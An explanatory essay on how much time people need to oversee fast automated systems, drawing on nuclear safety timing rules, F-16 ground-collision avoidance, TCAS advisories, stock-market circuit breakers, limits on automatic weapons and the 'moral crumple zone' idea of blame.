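Nuclear regulators apply the time test before anyone builds the plant. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a plant to stay safe for about 30 minutes after a fault without human action. Operators may act sooner, but the argument for the plant's safety must not depend on it. For faults that need a response within that time, the safety systems should start automatically.

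ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains how inspectors should check the timing. In effect, the designer has to show that

the longer of (30 minutes) and (time to notice, understand and plan) + time to act < time until the safety system must start.

The period begins at the first indication in the control room that a safety system is needed. Under the western European regulators' equivalent rule, it begins slightly earlier, when the fault occurs.

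Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to understand a fault and 8 minutes to act, and the safety system must start within 35 minutes. The crew would normally finish with 15 minutes to spare. But the rule counts 30 minutes in place of the 12, which brings the total to 38 minutes, so the design fails. The designer could automate the response or fit a larger cooling tank so that the fault takes longer to become dangerous.

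Engineers model the fault to find how much time is available, and use task analysis, simulators and observation to find how much the crew needs. They should also check whether a small delay would turn success into disaster. The 30-minute figure is what ONR calls a design principle and doesn't come from any such measurement. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once.

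A fixed half-hour is too cautious for some jobs, and ONR allows exceptions. A crane driver is already at the controls, gets a clear alarm and only ever has to stop the crane, so a designer may count on a much faster response. In the laboratory, practice can make a response automatic under these same conditions.

The United States has a standard for the same problem, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, set out how to decide which actions designers could leave to operators and which they had to automate. Under this approach, the minimum delay depends on the type of event and can come to about 7 minutes for fairly common disturbances, 14 for infrequent ones and 26 for the most serious faults. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and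 track the times.

American regulators considered automating more of the actions that operators took after an accident, as NRC's *Item B-17* describes. In 1982 the staff assumed that trained, practised operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000. On those figures, automation would cut early failures a hundredfold.

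Yet the NRC closed the issue in 2000 without any new requirement, because it judged that better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and risk studies of each plant had addressed the concern. The failure rates were assumptions, and the staff thought their cost-benefit comparison could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The decision is still an example of a regulator accepting training, among other measures, in place of further automation. It concerned emergencies in which operators often have minutes to respond.

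### How an F-16 works out that its pilot is out of time

In a nuclear plant, the machine acts first and people take over later, while a safety system on the F-16 fighter leaves the pilot in control until almost the last moment.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happened when an undamaged aircraft hit the ground. Hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness, and pilots can also become disoriented or too absorbed in a task to notice the ground. A warning is no use to an unconscious pilot, however well trained. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA therefore developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service in 2014. It works as follows:

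1. The computer predicts the aircraft's path from its position, motion and performance.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
3. It calculates how much time is left before a recovery would come too late.
4. When 1.5 seconds are left, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

The pilot can override it. In effect, the computer keeps measuring the intervention window and acts when the window has nearly closed.

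The developers got the figure of 1.5 seconds from test pilots, who flew towards terrain and rated how anxious they felt with different amounts of time left. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that pilots trusted the system partly because it did not step in before they would have pulled up themselves. An alert pilot therefore gives up almost nothing by having it switched on.

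The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). She was announcing its sale to Israel, and nobody can prove that all of those pilots would otherwise have crashed, but some cases leave little doubt. A student pilot in Arizona had lost consciousness and was heading for the ground when the system levelled the wings and put the jet into a climb. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

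An automatic response can also cause accidents. On the 737 MAX, software that acted on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The designers of ground-collision systems try to avoid this by ranking their aims. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents open-source versions, puts "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and avoiding the ground third. If the computer can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing. This allows some crashes that a system that intervened more readily might have prevented, but pilots tend to switch off a system that keeps interfering, which removes its protection entirely.

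In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a test for putting such systems in light aircraft. At the moment it takes over, the system must be more likely than an average pilot to avoid the ground, though it need not be perfect. They suggest that taking over with 4 to 10 seconds left would be acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot, which is much earlier than in a fighter.

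They also limit how often the system may create a danger where there was none. Both parts of the test fit into one inequality. Automation saves lives overall if

rate of real emergencies × (machine's success rate − person's success rate) > rate of accidents the machine causes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft heads for the ground once in 100,000 flying hours, that pilots recover 60% of the time and that the system recovers 98% of the time. The system then prevents one crash in about 263,000 hours, so to reduce crashes overall it must cause fewer than one in that time. If training raised the pilots' success rate to 90%, the system would prevent only one crash in 1.25 million hours, so it would have to cause far fewer crashes to be worth using.

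### Who should fly the escape from a mid-air collision?

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that detects other aircraft on a collision course. It first warns the crew. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. *Automatic airborne collision avoidance systems*, from the pilots' federation IFALPA, states that pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the system strengthens or reverses its instruction.

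That leaves enough time for a trained response, but Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) concluded from radar recordings of the busiest part of European airspace that crews often fly the advisories incorrectly. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* reports that, in this research, crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases.

Those figures come from early in the manoeuvre. Twelve seconds after the advisory, crews were doing much better, but they were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly, and more of them were overreacting. Another European study estimated that crews fail to follow only about 11% of advisories. The studies measured different things, and the radar recordings can't show why a crew didn't fly an advisory as instructed.

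Gaps in training may partly explain why crews do not follow some advisories. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that about 5% of pilots involved in such cases had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Pilots also practise "crossing" advisories, which require passing through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

Airbus let the autopilot fly the collision-avoidance manoeuvre instead of the pilots. Without this function, pilots have to switch off the autopilot and adjust the nose by hand until the aircraft climbs or descends at the right rate, a technique they rarely practise and must perform under stress. With it, the autopilot follows the instruction to climb or descend while the crew monitors it and informs air traffic control. Airbus' *Preventing mid air collisions with smart automation* (2023) says the purpose is to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions by the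 crew.

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) offers the best comparison of training and automation. Pilots in the study complied fully in 68% of the test runs. A training programme was effective. An automatic response increased the share of runs with full compliance, but did much worse than pilots on crossing climbs. An airline that relied on an overall average could therefore miss the cases where its crews still had to be ready.

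Pilots also need to know in advance which instruction to follow when two conflict. In 2002, over southern Germany, the crew of a Russian airliner received a TCAS instruction to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended and hit a cargo jet whose crew was also descending, on an instruction from its own TCAS. The collision killed 71 people. Aviation authorities have since ruled that TCAS takes precedence, so pilots no longer have to choose within seconds.

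### Stopping the market for 15 minutes

Some processes can simply be stopped. Stock exchanges, for example, have circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two limits don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Separate rules pause individual shares for at least five minutes when their prices move too sharply.

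A halt gives traders minutes, instead of fractions of a second, to check prices, find money and switch off faulty programs.

Even a very short pause may help. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes amid heavy automated selling. A Chicago exchange's computer paused trading in the main share-index futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then recovered. Nobody can be sure that the pause caused the recovery. Five seconds is too short for much human thought, so if the pause did help, it may have done so mainly by letting buy orders arrive.

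American exchanges halted the whole market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days the index closed down by more than the 7% that triggers a halt, with losses as large as 12%, and on the other day it recovered to a loss of about 5%. An industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended. But there was no similar market without such halts for comparison, and the exchanges helped judge their own rule.

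China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day, and three days later it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which people rush to sell because they fear that a halt will stop them from selling. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, so a little panic after the first halt was enough to trigger the second.

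The same approach could help people who oversee AI agents. If an agent's payments take effect only after an hour, a reviewer has an hour to cancel a wrong one. The delay matters little if the payment is a monthly bill, but it could do harm if the money is for an urgent repair.

In a missile attack, a delay can lead to deaths. Suppose a battery has time to fire twice at an incoming missile, and each shot has an independent 80% chance of destroying it. The chance of stopping the missile is 96%. If the crew uses the time for one shot to get a second opinion, the chance falls to 80%. The second opinion is worth having only if it prevents enough wrong launches to make up for that.

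### Deciding before the machine starts

When a process is too fast to supervise and too urgent to slow down, people can still decide where, when and against what the machine may act. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 happened on a highway with cross traffic, a type of road Tesla had not designed Autopilot for. American investigators later recommended that carmakers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. If Autopilot had been unavailable there, the driver would have had to steer, and would have had no reason to rely on the car to detect the truck.

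For a weapon, commanders can set limits on place, time and type of target. The following formula shows why they matter:

expected wrong engagements = friendly aircraft per hour in the area × hours in automatic mode × chance of misidentifying each one.

Suppose six friendly aircraft cross the area each hour, the system stays in automatic mode all day, and it would fire on one friendly aircraft in 1,000. It would then make 0.144 wrong engagements a day, or about one a week. If the commander moves most flights elsewhere, so that one crosses each hour, and allows automatic fire only during a one-hour period when an attack is likely, the rate falls to 0.001 a day. The risk is 144 times smaller, although neither the crew nor the computer has improved. However, the battery won't fire automatically at a missile that arrives during the other 23 hours.

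Limits on the type of target help only if the machine can recognise the type. In 1991 an Iraqi missile threatened a group of warships, and the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. An automatic gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri. Limiting the gun to missiles would not have helped, because it treated the chaff as a missile. Limiting the direction of fire might have helped if somebody had expected the Missouri to be there.

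Decisions made in advance also go out of date. A car can be set not to steer itself through roadworks on its map, but that doesn't cover roadworks a crew set up that morning. The school in Minab was still on a list of military sites years after it had stopped being a military site. Someone has to review the limits regularly and remove those whose reasons no longer hold. A missile battery's limits might need review every few hours, and a car's map every day.

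### The moral crumple zone

Organisations sometimes keep a person in charge of a fast machine even when that person can do very little. If there is an accident, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

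One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame, although a light in the control room had misled them into thinking an open valve was closed. In a similar case, an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director after the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003.

The Uber crash in Tempe is harder to classify. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had designed a job in which it was very hard to stay attentive for hours, and had done little to check that the driver was watching the road. But investigators found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the impact. The driver therefore had some control, and some of the blame seems fair.

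A reasonable test is whether a trained and attentive person could usually have prevented the accident in the time available. If not, the responsibility belongs to the people who chose the machine, set its limits or decided that a person could supervise it. The nuclear rule bars designers from counting on operators during the first 30 minutes, so a designer can hardly blame operators for failing to save the plant in ten.

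Removing the overseer can leave nobody responsible for the decision. An organisation can prevent this by recording who approved each automatic response and each limit, and what evidence they had.

### What training is for after the change

People still need training when a machine makes the fastest decisions, but for different tasks. Nuclear operators have to manage the plant after the first half-hour and notice if a safety system fails to start. ONR wants designs that let operators start a safety system by hand but not cancel one that is working correctly. Training can therefore concentrate on diagnosis, where operators have time to use what they have learned.

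Airline crews have to know which cases the automation handles badly. If automatic responses do worst in crossing climbs, crews should practise those more than simple ones, but they currently seem to practise them less. Crews also have to keep flying ordinary advisories by hand, because not every aircraft has the Airbus function. Only about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft had it in September 2021, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

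The people who set the limits need training too. A commander who chooses an area and a time for automatic fire should know how often the system misidentifies aircraft and what it can't tell apart. In an exercise, commanders could set the limits, then learn of an unexpected friendly flight and check whether those limits would have protected it. Unlike the radar crew, who might have ten seconds to act, they would have hours to learn from the result.
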